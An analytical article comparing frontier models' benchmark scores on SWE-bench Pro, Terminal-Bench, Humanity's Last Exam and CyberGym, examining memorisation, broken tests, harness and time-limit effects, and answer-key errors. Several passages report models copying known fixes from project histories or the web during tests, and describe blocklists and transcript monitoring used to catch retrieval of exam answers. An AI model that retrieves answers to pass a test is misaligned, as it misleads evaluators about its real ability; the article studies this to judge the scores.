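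Knowledge of how the projects later developed more likely explains many of the passes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests for Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, required a setting called `edit_only` that the issue didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this setting around version 4.1, and its solution used it. The model may not have memorised the patch, but it had information about the answer that the issue and the old code didn't provide.

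Mythos Preview probably did the same on many of the flawed problems, and Opus 4.7 must have done so on some. Anthropic's auditor is least likely to detect this kind of memorisation, because a single remembered name looks like ordinary overlap. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 also held on SWE-bench Verified after Anthropic's filtering. If memorisation inflated that lead and the filter missed it, the result for SWE-bench Pro is less trustworthy.

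### What OpenAI said about SWE-bench Pro

In its launch table for GPT-5.5, OpenAI put an asterisk next to SWE-bench Pro, with a warning that Buntz quotes as "evidence of memorization". The asterisk marks the whole row, so the warning applies to GPT-5.5's 58.6% as well as to Opus 4.7's 64.3%.

OpenAI published no filtered scores with the warning. In *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, ddxgz notes that OpenAI also did not say whether GPT-5.5 itself showed signs of memorisation, and argues that the two companies' scores are not directly comparable. The 19.2-point gap would be about right if GPT-5.5 memorised about as many answers as Mythos Preview, because the effects would roughly cancel out, but it would overstate the difference in skill if GPT-5.5 memorised far fewer.

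By July 2026 OpenAI had also audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 problems are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 problems as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher then investigated these and confirmed that 200 were broken, while a separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each problem, confirmed 249. SWE-bench Verified had many of the same faults, such as tests that require details the problem doesn't state.

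Some problems had the opposite fault, with tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named it the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 problems. The LessWrong audit of 100 randomly chosen problems found many more examples. One task is to let people register on a forum with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. Another task's tests come from a version of a project that contained a bug, so a correct solution fails.

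The calculation used for SWE-bench Verified gives much weaker evidence of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro. Mythos Preview failed about 162 of the 731 problems. Besides the 69 problems with lax tests, the engineers found 180 with flaws that work against a correct solution, so Mythos Preview must have passed at least 18 of those. The true number is surely higher, because 18 assumes that it solved every other problem. The equivalent minimum was 51 on SWE-bench Verified, which has fewer problems. Mythos Preview could therefore have reached its score on SWE-bench Pro without much memorisation.

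Broken problems also don't explain a lead by themselves, since every model is tested on the same ones. A problem that no model can pass adds a failure to every model's score and narrows the gap. Broken problems favour Mythos Preview only if it passes more of them than its rivals do, through better guesses or better memory.

### Copying the answer during the test

A model can also get a known answer without having memorised it. A software repository usually records every change, and in some test setups this record includes the later fix. The model can find the fix with a simple command, or download the repaired version from the internet. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after catching some models copying fixes from project histories.

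Access to the answers can raise a score considerably. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, describes a June study by Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Cursor found that Opus 4.8, the successor to Opus 4.7, had retrieved the fix in 63% of the SWE-bench Pro problems it passed. Its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% once Cursor cut off access to the answers. That drop of 14.1 points is slightly larger than Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.7.

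The study also suggests that the model often copied answers to problems it could have solved itself. Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix on about 55% of all the problems, but its score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer do so. It could apparently solve about three-quarters of those problems without copying. The same is probably true of memorised answers, so the harsh calculation above probably exaggerates their effect.

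Older Claude models seem to have depended much less on copying. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, hid the project histories and blocked GitHub, which hosts most of the projects. Its paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports 56.7% for Opus 4.6, above Anthropic's 53.4%, and 51.4% for Opus 4.5, almost the same as Anthropic's 51.6%. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in OpenAI's Codex harness, 3 points below OpenAI's figure.

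Anthropic doesn't say in its description of the SWE-bench runs whether it hid the project histories from Mythos Preview. If it didn't, some of the lead may come from the model being better at finding existing fixes in them. The auditor would probably have detected exact copies, but it could have missed fixes that the model had reworked. Repeating Cursor's experiment with Mythos Preview would settle this, but outsiders had no access to the model.

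### A different repair test

Datacurve, the company behind a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, audited SWE-bench Pro in May 2026. It tested ten combinations of model and settings on 30 randomly chosen problems, three times each (ProPakistani, *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models*, 2026). The automatic grading was wrong in about a third of the attempts Datacurve reviewed (VentureBeat, *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*). It rejected a correct fix in 24% of attempts and accepted an incorrect one in 8.5% (Machine Herald, 2026). Datacurve had a commercial reason to find fault, but OpenAI's audit also suggests problems with the benchmark.

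DeepSWE has 113 tasks from 91 projects. Its task descriptions are less than half as long as those on SWE-bench Pro, and its reference solutions add more than five times as much code. GPT-5.5 scored 70% (±4 points) on DeepSWE and Opus 4.7 scored 54% (±5 points), whereas Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by 5.7 points on SWE-bench Pro.

DeepSWE's larger tasks and less detailed instructions may suit GPT-5.5 better, so the reversal need not come from memorisation. But it shows that a ranking at software repair can depend heavily on the benchmark. Mythos Preview was not on DeepSWE's leaderboard, and its 19.2-point lead over GPT-5.5 might have been much smaller there.

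## Who leads at command-line work, and why are there two scores?

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are almost level on Terminal-Bench 2.0. In the companies' own tests, GPT-5.5 scored 82.7%, Mythos Preview 82.0% and Opus 4.7 69.4%. Anthropic also published a second score for Mythos Preview, 92.1%, measured with repaired tasks and much longer time limits. Neither company published a GPT-5.5 score under those conditions, so the second score doesn't establish a clear lead for Mythos Preview.

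Even the first set of scores is hard to compare because results on this benchmark depend heavily on the harness and the model's speed.

### What a task looks like

According to Epoch AI, a Terminal-Bench task consists of a written instruction, a container and a test script. The container is an isolated computer environment with the files and software the task needs. The model types commands and reads the output until it ends the attempt or runs out of time. The test script then checks what the model has left in the container.

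Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a task called bn-fit-modify that requires a model to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some models begin by installing Python's usual data analysis packages, while others write the mathematics from scratch using only what comes with Python, and either approach can pass.

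Each attempt passes or fails. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of AI agents, notes that official submissions include five attempts at each task and may not change the limits on time, memory or processing power. A model that succeeds in three of five attempts at a task scores 0.6, and the final score is the average over all 89 tasks.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 dates from November 2025. Merrill and Shaw (2025), in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, presented it as a harder and better-checked replacement for the original, released that May. One of the original tasks involved downloading a YouTube video, and a solution that worked one day could fail the next because YouTube kept changing its defences against bots. Version 2.0 had similar problems, which are part of the reason Mythos Preview has a second score.

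### How Anthropic got 82.0%

Anthropic ran Mythos Preview in Terminus-2, a harness supplied with Terminal-Bench as a common baseline. The model made five attempts at each of the 89 tasks at max effort. It could use up to a million tokens per task and write up to 32,000 in a single reply. Anthropic kept the benchmark's standard time limits.

It also used a production endpoint, the kind of connection paying customers use. The choice of endpoint matters because the time a model spends thinking and writing counts toward the time limit.

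Suppose a task has a 15-minute limit and takes 40 rounds of commands. A model that needs 20 seconds per round finishes in just over 13 minutes. A model that needs 30 seconds per round would take 20 minutes, so it will probably fail even if all its commands are correct. A large model that thinks at length before each command is most likely to run out of time.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts they examined on version 2.1, the repaired version of the benchmark, had run out of time. The share was 68% in Anthropic's Claude Code harness and 18% in Google's Gemini CLI, although the two ran different sets of models.

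The statistical sampling task that Opus 4.7 solved in three of five attempts seems to be an example. Harbor lists timeout errors and a duration of 15 minutes for Opus 4.7, while GPT-5.5 took less than nine minutes.

A time limit is reasonable because users care how long a job takes, but it makes the score depend on speed as well as skill, and speed can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because its servers are busier at some hours, though it hasn't measured the effect.

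### Did Opus 4.7 run at a disadvantage?

Opus 4.7 reportedly ran without thinking, but outside tests suggest that this explains little of Mythos Preview's 12.6-point lead. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard* gives Opus 4.7 68.5% in Terminus-2. On version 2.1, the Terminal-Bench team measured 66.1% in Terminus-2 and 69.7% in Claude Code. The highest of these scores is only 0.3 points above Anthropic's 69.4%. If turning thinking on added many points, at least one of them would probably be higher, unless these testers had also turned it off.

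### Where the 92.1% comes from

Anthropic gave two reasons for running the benchmark a second time. The time limits were sometimes too strict for models that think at length, which could hide real improvements. Some tasks also had ambiguous instructions or allowed too little memory. For the second run, Anthropic used the corrections then available for version 2.1 and raised the time limit to four hours, roughly four times the standard one. Mythos Preview's failure rate fell from 18% to 7.9%.

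The finished version 2.1 came out a month later, on 6 May. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), it repairs 28 of the 89 tasks. Buchanan and colleagues sort the faults into three groups, with some tasks in more than one:

- In 57% of the 28 tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. One task, query-optimize, failed any solution that changed a single byte of the database file, but the instructions didn't mention this rule.
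- In 43%, something outside the task had changed since the benchmark came out, such as a software package or a website.
- In 29%, the limits on time, memory or processing power were too tight for a valid solution to finish reliably.

The repairs raised the pass rate on five tasks from 15% or less to more than 50%, mostly because the old tests had been rejecting valid solutions.

Anthropic changed the tasks and the time limit together, so its two scores don't show how much each change contributed. Other models' scores give some idea of the effect of repairing the tasks alone. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists scores on both versions for 14 combinations of model and harness. The average gain was just under 5 points, but the changes range from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 12.1. Opus 4.6 gained 0.9 points in Terminus-2, one of the smallest gains, and 12.1 in Claude Code, the largest.

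A later model's score suggests that the extra time helped Mythos Preview more than the task repairs did. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos Preview's June upgrade. It scored 80.4% on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard in Terminus-2, with the repaired tasks and the standard limits. That is nearly 12 points below Mythos Preview's second score. Fable 5's added safeguards may have caused it to fail some tasks, and an outside team ran the test. Still, if the repairs explained most of Mythos Preview's rise to 92.1%, it would be surprising for an upgraded model to score so much lower.

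### What the GPT-5.4 run adds

Anthropic also tested GPT-5.4 under both sets of conditions, using Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line programming tool. The table shows the results as percentages.

| Conditions | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4, tested by Anthropic | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version 2.0, standard time limits | 82.0 | 68.3 | 13.7 |
| Version 2.1 fixes, four-hour limits | 92.1 | 75.3 | 16.8 |

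Both models scored higher under the relaxed conditions, and Mythos Preview gained more. This fits Anthropic's argument that the standard conditions understated its model's ability. Having a competitor's score under the same relaxed conditions also makes Mythos Preview's second score more informative.

However, GPT-5.4 had already scored about as well elsewhere without the repaired tasks and four hours it needed in Anthropic's tests. OpenAI reported 75.1% for it on version 2.0, and Snorkel AI lists 76.0% on that version in Codex CLI.

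GPT-5.4 may have scored lower in Anthropic's test because it ran more slowly and lost points to the time limit. Anthropic notes that developers can reserve hardware to test their own models, which outside testers can't easily do. A lower effort setting could also have reduced the score. In either case, Anthropic's version 2.0 result probably understates GPT-5.4's ability, and the 16.8-point gap under the relaxed conditions may also be too large.

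### Why 92.1% and 82.7% are not comparable

Mythos Preview's 92.1% and GPT-5.5's 82.7% come from different task versions and time limits, and probably different harnesses. The 92.1% would not qualify as an official submission, because the rules forbid changing the time limits. The Terminal-Bench team later adopted a version numbering system that follows the same principle. Testers have to rerun every model if a new version changes what the model works with, such as the instructions or the time limit, but they can regrade existing attempts if only the test scripts change.

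Adding GPT-5.4's 7-point gain to GPT-5.5's score gives an uncertain estimate of about 90% for GPT-5.5 under the relaxed conditions. The estimate could be too high, because part of GPT-5.4's gain may only have made up for a disadvantage in Anthropic's setup. It could also be too low, because GPT-5.5 may have lost more of its tasks to time limits or faulty tests than GPT-5.4 did.

GPT-5.5 has come close to 92.1% in a different harness, LemonHarness. The *LemonHarness Technical Report* (2026) gives its average score on version 2.1 as 91.8% over three runs, which scored 94.4%, 92.1% and 88.8%. The people who built the harness also ran the tests, so the result may be somewhat flattering. But it is more than 8 points above GPT-5.5's score in Codex CLI, and it shows that a score above 90% doesn't require a model as restricted as Mythos Preview.

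### How much the harness matters

The Terminal-Bench team and its partners have run several models in both Terminus-2 and the harness made by each model's developer. The table gives their percentage scores on version 2.1. The figures for GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 come from Snorkel AI's page, and the rest come from the Terminal-Bench leaderboard.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Developer's own harness | Difference |
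| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 36.9 | 66.1 | 29.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.8 | 77.3 | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 5.2 |
| Opus 4.6 | 63.8 | 70.1 | 6.3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 66.1 | 69.7 | 3.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 74.6 | 78.9 | 4.3 |
| Fable 5 | 80.4 | 83.1 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 66.3 | −8.1 |

Every OpenAI and Anthropic model in the table scored higher in its developer's harness than in Terminus-2, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored lower in Gemini CLI. The difference between GPT-5.4's two scores is larger than most gaps between competing models. GPT-5.4 would place below Opus 4.6 in a comparison that ran GPT-5.4 only in Terminus-2, but 7 points above it if each model ran in its developer's harness.

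Most of GPT-5.4's roughly 20-point gap between the two harnesses comes from speed. When Buchanan and colleagues repeated the tests with time limits up to 32 times the standard length, that gap mostly disappeared, and GPT-5.4 mini's shrank from 30 points to 5. So the models could solve many of the same tasks in Terminus-2, but took too long under the standard limits.

This may also explain why GPT-5.5 loses so much less in Terminus-2 than GPT-5.4 does. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 produces tokens about as fast as GPT-5.4 but used fewer of them on Terminal-Bench, which would leave it more time to spare.

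### Does Mythos Preview lead in the same harness?

Mythos Preview's 82.0% comes from Terminus-2. OpenAI's launch post doesn't name the harness behind GPT-5.5's 82.7%. It was probably Codex CLI or something similar, because the Terminal-Bench team got nearly the same score for GPT-5.5, 83.4%, in Codex CLI on version 2.1, but 78.2% in Terminus-2. If so, the near-tie is between GPT-5.5 in a harness that suits it and Mythos Preview in a generic one.

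Vals AI tested GPT-5.5 on version 2.0 in Terminus-2 and got 73.2%, which would put Mythos Preview 8.8 points ahead. The real lead is probably smaller. Vals AI lists a duration of 38 minutes for GPT-5.5 and 11 minutes for Opus 4.7, so GPT-5.5 may have been running slowly and failing tasks because it ran out of time. Mythos Preview's score also comes from its developer, whose result is likely to be more favourable than an outsider's.

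Comparing Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 is fairer, because the same team tested both. Fable 5 led by 2.2 points in Terminus-2, while GPT-5.5 led by 0.3 points when each model used its own company's harness. Both differences are too small to separate the models. This is only indirect evidence about Mythos Preview, an earlier model, but it suggests that any lead it had over GPT-5.5 under standard limits was a few points at most.

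Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview gives no Claude Code result. The model might have scored higher in Claude Code, as the other Claude models did on version 2.1. It might also have scored lower, as Opus 4.6 did on version 2.0, where Snorkel AI lists it at 58.0% in Claude Code and 62.9% in Terminus-2.

GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 is more secure. It is 13.3 points in the developers' figures, 13.7 on version 2.1 with each company's own harness, and 12.1 with Terminus-2. Even in Vals AI's test, where GPT-5.5 may have run slowly, it was 4.7 points ahead.

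### What memory limits can change

Scores can also depend on the computers that run the containers. Anthropic discovered this when its Terminal-Bench results didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because containers crashed, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

The cause was how Anthropic enforced the memory limits. Each task specifies how much memory and processing power the model should have. Anthropic's system shut down a container if it exceeded that amount even for a moment, while the official leaderboard ran on a service that allowed short bursts above the limit.

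Anthropic then ran version 2.0 under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time. The results fell into two stages:

- Between strict enforcement and three times the specified resources, the rate of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%. The score didn't change by more than chance would explain, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway.
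- Between three times the specified resources and no limit, the error rate fell only a little further, to 0.5%, but the score rose by almost 4 points. The model could now use methods that need a lot of memory.

The score rose by 6 points from the strictest limits to the loosest, which is very unlikely to be chance. The bn-fit-modify task shows how this can happen. With plenty of memory, a model can install the usual data packages and solve the problem. Under strict limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the model has written any of its solution. A model that writes the mathematics from scratch can pass either way, so strict limits favour models that happen to start with the method that needs less memory.

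Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, whose coding tasks need less memory. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points on 227 problems with ten attempts each.

For Mythos Preview's 82.0%, Anthropic guaranteed each container the specified resources and let it use up to three times as much. In the study, that setting prevented most crashes without making the test noticeably easier. OpenAI didn't publish its memory settings for GPT-5.5. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of differences under 3 points unless the testers document and match their setups. GPT-5.5 leads by only 0.7 points.

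### The benchmark since April

Later models have improved only a little on the April scores for version 2.1. Snorkel AI now lists that version as archived, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the top with 87.4%. GPT-5.5 is about 4 points behind at 83.2%, after a small revision. The leaderboard has no entry for Mythos Preview.

Version 3.0 replaced the old tasks with 74 harder ones in seven fields. The best models scored only about 34% at its launch, according to Terminal-Bench. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* reports that version 4.0 cut the set to 66 tasks. Of the eight tasks removed, two had become too easy and two others had public solutions.

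Version 4.0 also dealt with the problem that led Anthropic to publish a second score. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the Terminal-Bench team says leading models rarely or never reach. The team set the limits with the method from Anthropic's infrastructure study, whose author ran the calibration tests. The project's instructions now use version 4.1. On Snorkel AI's archived page, a system called Copilot Fusion leads that version with 71.2%, followed by Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 with 65.8% each.

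The harder tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0 separate some models that scored similarly on version 2.1. In Claude Code, Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.2 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 points on version 3.0. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which nearly tied, could likewise differ more on harder tasks. The launch results for version 3.0 include neither model, but their successors were still close, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 34.4% and Fable 5 at 33.8%.

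## What does the lead on expert questions show?

Apart from SWE-bench Pro, Mythos Preview has its largest lead on Humanity's Last Exam, where it scores about 10 points above Opus 4.7 and 12 to 15 above GPT-5.5. The exam's answer key has many errors, but they are unlikely to have created a lead this large. Memorisation is harder to rule out, because Anthropic published no check for it on this exam.

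### Writing and filtering the questions

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organised the exam when leading models were scoring above 90% on older tests of knowledge. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe how they collected the questions. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, competing for $500,000 in prizes. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. A question had to pass three stages:

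1. The contributor submitted the question with a short answer and a rationale, which is a written explanation of why the answer is correct.
2. Several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, tried to answer it. A short-answer question went forward only if every model failed. On multiple-choice questions the organisers allowed for a lucky guess.
3. Experts with graduate degrees reviewed the questions that were left, and the organisers made the final selection.

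Contributors made about 70,000 attempts at the second stage. About 13,000 questions went on to review, and 2,500 are in the public exam. About two-fifths of the exam's questions are on mathematics, roughly a quarter are multiple-choice, and about one in seven includes an image.

One published question describes a small oval bone in a hummingbird's tail, embedded in the tissue that attaches a tail muscle, and the model has to say how many paired tendons the bone supports. The answer is a single number, so it is easy to grade, but few people outside bird anatomy would know it. University of Sydney (2026) lists this question alongside others on translating an ancient Palmyrene inscription and identifying closed syllables in Biblical Hebrew.

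The organisers also removed questions whose answers were easy to find online. A person checked for this whenever a model failed a question on its own but got it right with web search.

A second model picks out the final answer, compares it with the answer key and marks it right or wrong, allowing small differences in numbers.

### What tools add

With tools, a model can look up facts and run calculations instead of relying only on its own knowledge and reasoning, so its score partly measures how well it does research. The table shows how much tools raised each model's score. The last column divides that gain by the share of questions the model missed without tools.

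| Model | No tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) | Gain as a share of missed questions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 18 |
| Opus 4.7 | 46.9 | 54.7 | 7.8 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 43.1 | 57.2 | 14.1 | 25 |

With tools, the two Claude models gained almost the same number of points, and GPT-5.5 gained about 3 more. But GPT-5.5 had missed more questions without tools, and its gain was the same as Mythos Preview's when measured as a share of the questions each had missed.

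Tools narrow Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 from 15.4 to 12.5 points, and its lead over GPT-5.5 Pro from 13.7 to 7.5. Some of the lead without tools therefore came from questions that OpenAI's models could answer once they could search or calculate. The lead over Opus 4.7 stays at about 10 points.

OpenAI's best score with tools in April came from an older model, GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI lists it at 58.7%, which is 1.5 points above GPT-5.5 Pro and 6 points below Mythos Preview.

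According to Point Estimate, Mythos Preview did not have the top score on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions. This is some evidence that its lead on expert questions isn't simply due to having stored more facts, because it should then have led on SimpleQA Verified too.

Thinking seems to matter at least as much as tools for Opus 4.7. All Things How lists its score with tools at low effort as 43.0%, below the 46.9% it got without tools. With tools, Opus 4.7 scored slightly higher at xhigh effort than at max, and using the xhigh score would reduce Mythos Preview's lead from 10.0 to 9.3 points.

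### How the two companies ran the exam

With tools, Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages, run code and write programs that called its other tools. It condensed its work so far every 50,000 tokens, which let it continue for up to 3 million tokens.

The questions and answers are public, so a model with web access might look up the answers. Anthropic took two precautions. The first was a blocklist, which stopped the model from opening any web address containing text on the list. The list covers whole sites, such as Hugging Face, which hosts the exam, and the homework site Course Hero. It also covers single pages, including the exam's paper and posts on X, Medium and Hacker News.

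A blocklist can't stop a model from finding a copy at an unlisted address. Anthropic therefore had Opus 4.6 read every transcript and flag any where the model seemed to have retrieved an answer from a source about the exam. Confirmed cases counted as wrong, even if the model could have solved the question unaided. Anthropic doesn't say how many there were.

OpenAI didn't name the search tools, the grader or any blocked sites for this exam in its launch post. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that search engines have indexed copies of the exam, which may inflate the scores of models tested without a filter. The 12.5-point gap understates Mythos Preview's lead if OpenAI filtered less strictly than Anthropic, and overstates it if OpenAI's search tools were worse. The comparison without tools is more reliable because it avoids both problems.

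Lenient grading could not plausibly explain the lead, although Opus 4.6 graded Mythos Preview's answers and might have been lenient towards another Claude model. Mythos Preview got about 1,420 questions right without tools, 385 more than GPT-5.5. To produce that difference, Opus 4.6 would have had to wrongly accept more than a quarter of those answers, when its task was only to compare short answers with a key.

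### Errors in the answer key

The filter that made the exam hard also let in questions with wrong answers. If the contributor's answer is wrong, a model that solves the question correctly appears to fail, and the question goes on to review. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answers. Nearly all of those 2,100 would have passed the filter and made up about 16% of the 13,000 questions sent to review.

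The reviewers could have caught the wrong answers, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, noticed the problem in 2025 while testing an agent on the exam. It then audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how an agent called Crow searched the scientific literature for evidence about each answer, and how independent experts also assessed the questions. Published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers and supported about half. The other 20% or so depended on interpretation.

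One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists had made at most a few atoms, each lasting about a thousandth of a second. In the Hacker News thread *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, Metacelsus cites the question as a sign that contributors were writing "gotchas" instead of deep questions. The prizes and the filter both rewarded questions that models got wrong, whatever the reason.

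The organisers responded with their own review. Phan and colleagues found that experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18% of questions in biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count as disagreement. They estimate 15.4% for the whole exam. They have also started HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep updating.

FutureHouse's finding alone has little effect on the April comparison. If 29% of 321 answers are wrong, 93 questions are affected, which is less than 4% of the exam. The number of errors in the other subjects matters more.

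### What happens when the errors are fixed?

In *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, tried to correct the entire exam. Outside experts first checked each question and answer. Several models then tried each question eight times, to show where they consistently disagreed with the answer key, and in-house experts made the decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged.

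Two expert teams independently repaired the questions that looked fixable, and a third group settled on the final wording. This produced 1,143 revised questions, though in some only the rationale was wrong, an error that doesn't affect scores. The remaining 689 are uncertain, many of them in physics, engineering and the humanities, where the reviewers often could not establish the right answer.

One repaired question concerns speculative decoding, a way to speed up text generation in which one model drafts tokens and another accepts or rejects them. The question is how often the second model should accept a token if both models are the same. The answer in the original key was less than always, on the grounds that different computing routines give slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, the correct answer in theory, which the old key counted as wrong.

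They tested several models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. The table gives percentage scores for three of the models. "Faulty questions" are those where the reviewers changed the question or the answer.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Faulty questions, original | Faulty questions, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
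| Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |

These figures also imply that about 26% of the questions were faulty, because Opus 4.6 gained 30.1 points on the faulty questions and 7.9 on the whole exam. The other two models' gains imply the same share.

That share may be somewhat too high. The reviewers used models' answers as evidence, so some of their corrections may lean towards what models tend to say, which would also exaggerate the gains. But the 689 uncertain questions, which the reviewers left unchanged, probably contain more errors.

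### Could errors explain the lead?

Nobody has published a Mythos Preview score on the corrected exam, but older models' scores suggest how its lead might change. Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.2 by 5.6 points on the original exam and 3.5 on the corrected version. Mythos Preview's 15.4-point lead over GPT-5.5 would still be large if it shrank similarly. It would be about 13 points if it fell by the same number of points, or just under 10 if it fell in the same proportion.

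The gap between the older models narrowed because Opus 4.6 had matched the faulty answer key more often than GPT-5.2, at 20.0% against 14.4%, but did slightly worse once the questions were fixed. Some of the wrong answers may have been in Opus 4.6's training data. It may also have made the same mistakes as the question writers, or interpreted a badly worded question as they intended.

For errors to explain the entire lead, Mythos Preview would have to match the key's faulty answers far more often than that. If 26% of the 2,500 questions are faulty, there are about 650 of them. Suppose GPT-5.5 matched the key on 15% of those, or about 98, much like GPT-5.2. Mythos Preview would need to match it on 385 more, for a total of about three-quarters of the faulty questions. It could hardly do that without memorising much of the exam, in which case it would have memorised many correct answers as well.

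### Could memorisation explain it?

The exam has been online since early 2025, so its questions and answers could easily have entered training data. The contamination chapter in Anthropic's card covers SWE-bench, CharXiv and MMMU-Pro, but not this exam. The blocklist only limits what the model can find during the test, so it doesn't address this problem.

The faulty questions would be a good test for memorisation. A model that reasons well should usually give a different answer from the key when the key is wrong, so one that keeps reproducing the wrong answers was probably trained on the key. The older models in the table matched the key on 14% to 20% of the faulty questions. A much higher figure for Mythos Preview would suggest memorisation. Anthropic could calculate that figure from its existing runs, but it published only the totals.

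Remembering an answer takes little thought, so a model that scored nearly as well at low effort as at max might have memorized many of the answers. Opus 4.7 gained about 12 points between low effort and its best setting, which suggests that many of its correct answers required reasoning. This evidence is imperfect, because a model may also search less at low effort. The card doesn't break down Mythos Preview's scores by effort level.

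The most direct test would use questions that no model could have seen. The organisers kept some private for this purpose, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reported a score on them in April.

Independent testing of a closely related model gives Anthropic's result some support. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* listed Fable 5, the public version of Mythos Preview's June upgrade, at 55.5% in August, with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. This is close to Mythos Preview's 56.8%, so the high score doesn't seem to depend on Anthropic's grader or test setup. But both tests used the same public questions, so the similar scores can't rule out memorisation.

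Smaller gaps on this exam are less reliable. In OpenAI's table, Opus 4.7 leads Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 2.5 points without tools, but Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026) ranked Google first on the exam in its own tests that month. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.7 is about four times as large as that 2.5-point gap.

All these models probably trained on text that discusses the exam, so some memorisation is likely. But Mythos Preview would have to have memorised much more than its rivals for this to produce a lead of 10 to 15 points. Mythos Preview was most likely better at expert questions, though the published scores may somewhat exaggerate its lead.

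### Scores since April

The lead over public models did not last long. Fable 5 nearly matched Mythos Preview in June, scoring 64.5% against 64.7% in Zoom's list of scores with tools. Without tools, AnotherWrapper's *Humanity's Last Exam (No Tools)* still listed Mythos 5, the restricted version of Fable 5, in first place on 20 August with 59%.

By late 2026 the best score on this exam with tools was 74.2%, from Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares it with 67.7% for Opus 5.5, 65.6% for Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra matches GPT-5.5 Pro's April score and is still 7.5 points behind Mythos Preview, although OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview on command-line work within weeks.

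Fable 5.2 may also be close to the highest score a model could fairly get on the original exam. If 26% of the questions are faulty, a model that answered all the others correctly and matched the answer key on a fifth of the faulty ones would score about 79%.

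## Was Mythos Preview ahead of GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity?

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, while anyone with a paid account could use GPT-5.5. Yet Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by just 1.3 points on CyberGym, the only security benchmark with April scores for all three models.

Some people concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated, and others that the benchmarks didn't measure what mattered. Later evidence suggests that Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at turning a known flaw into a working attack. The two models were close on most other security tests. Nobody has properly compared how well they find previously unknown flaws.

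### How CyberGym works

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, each based on a flaw that developers have fixed in open-source software. The model gets a short description of the flaw and has to make the unrepaired program crash. The crash counts only if the same attempt doesn't crash the repaired version, because otherwise the model may have triggered a different flaw.

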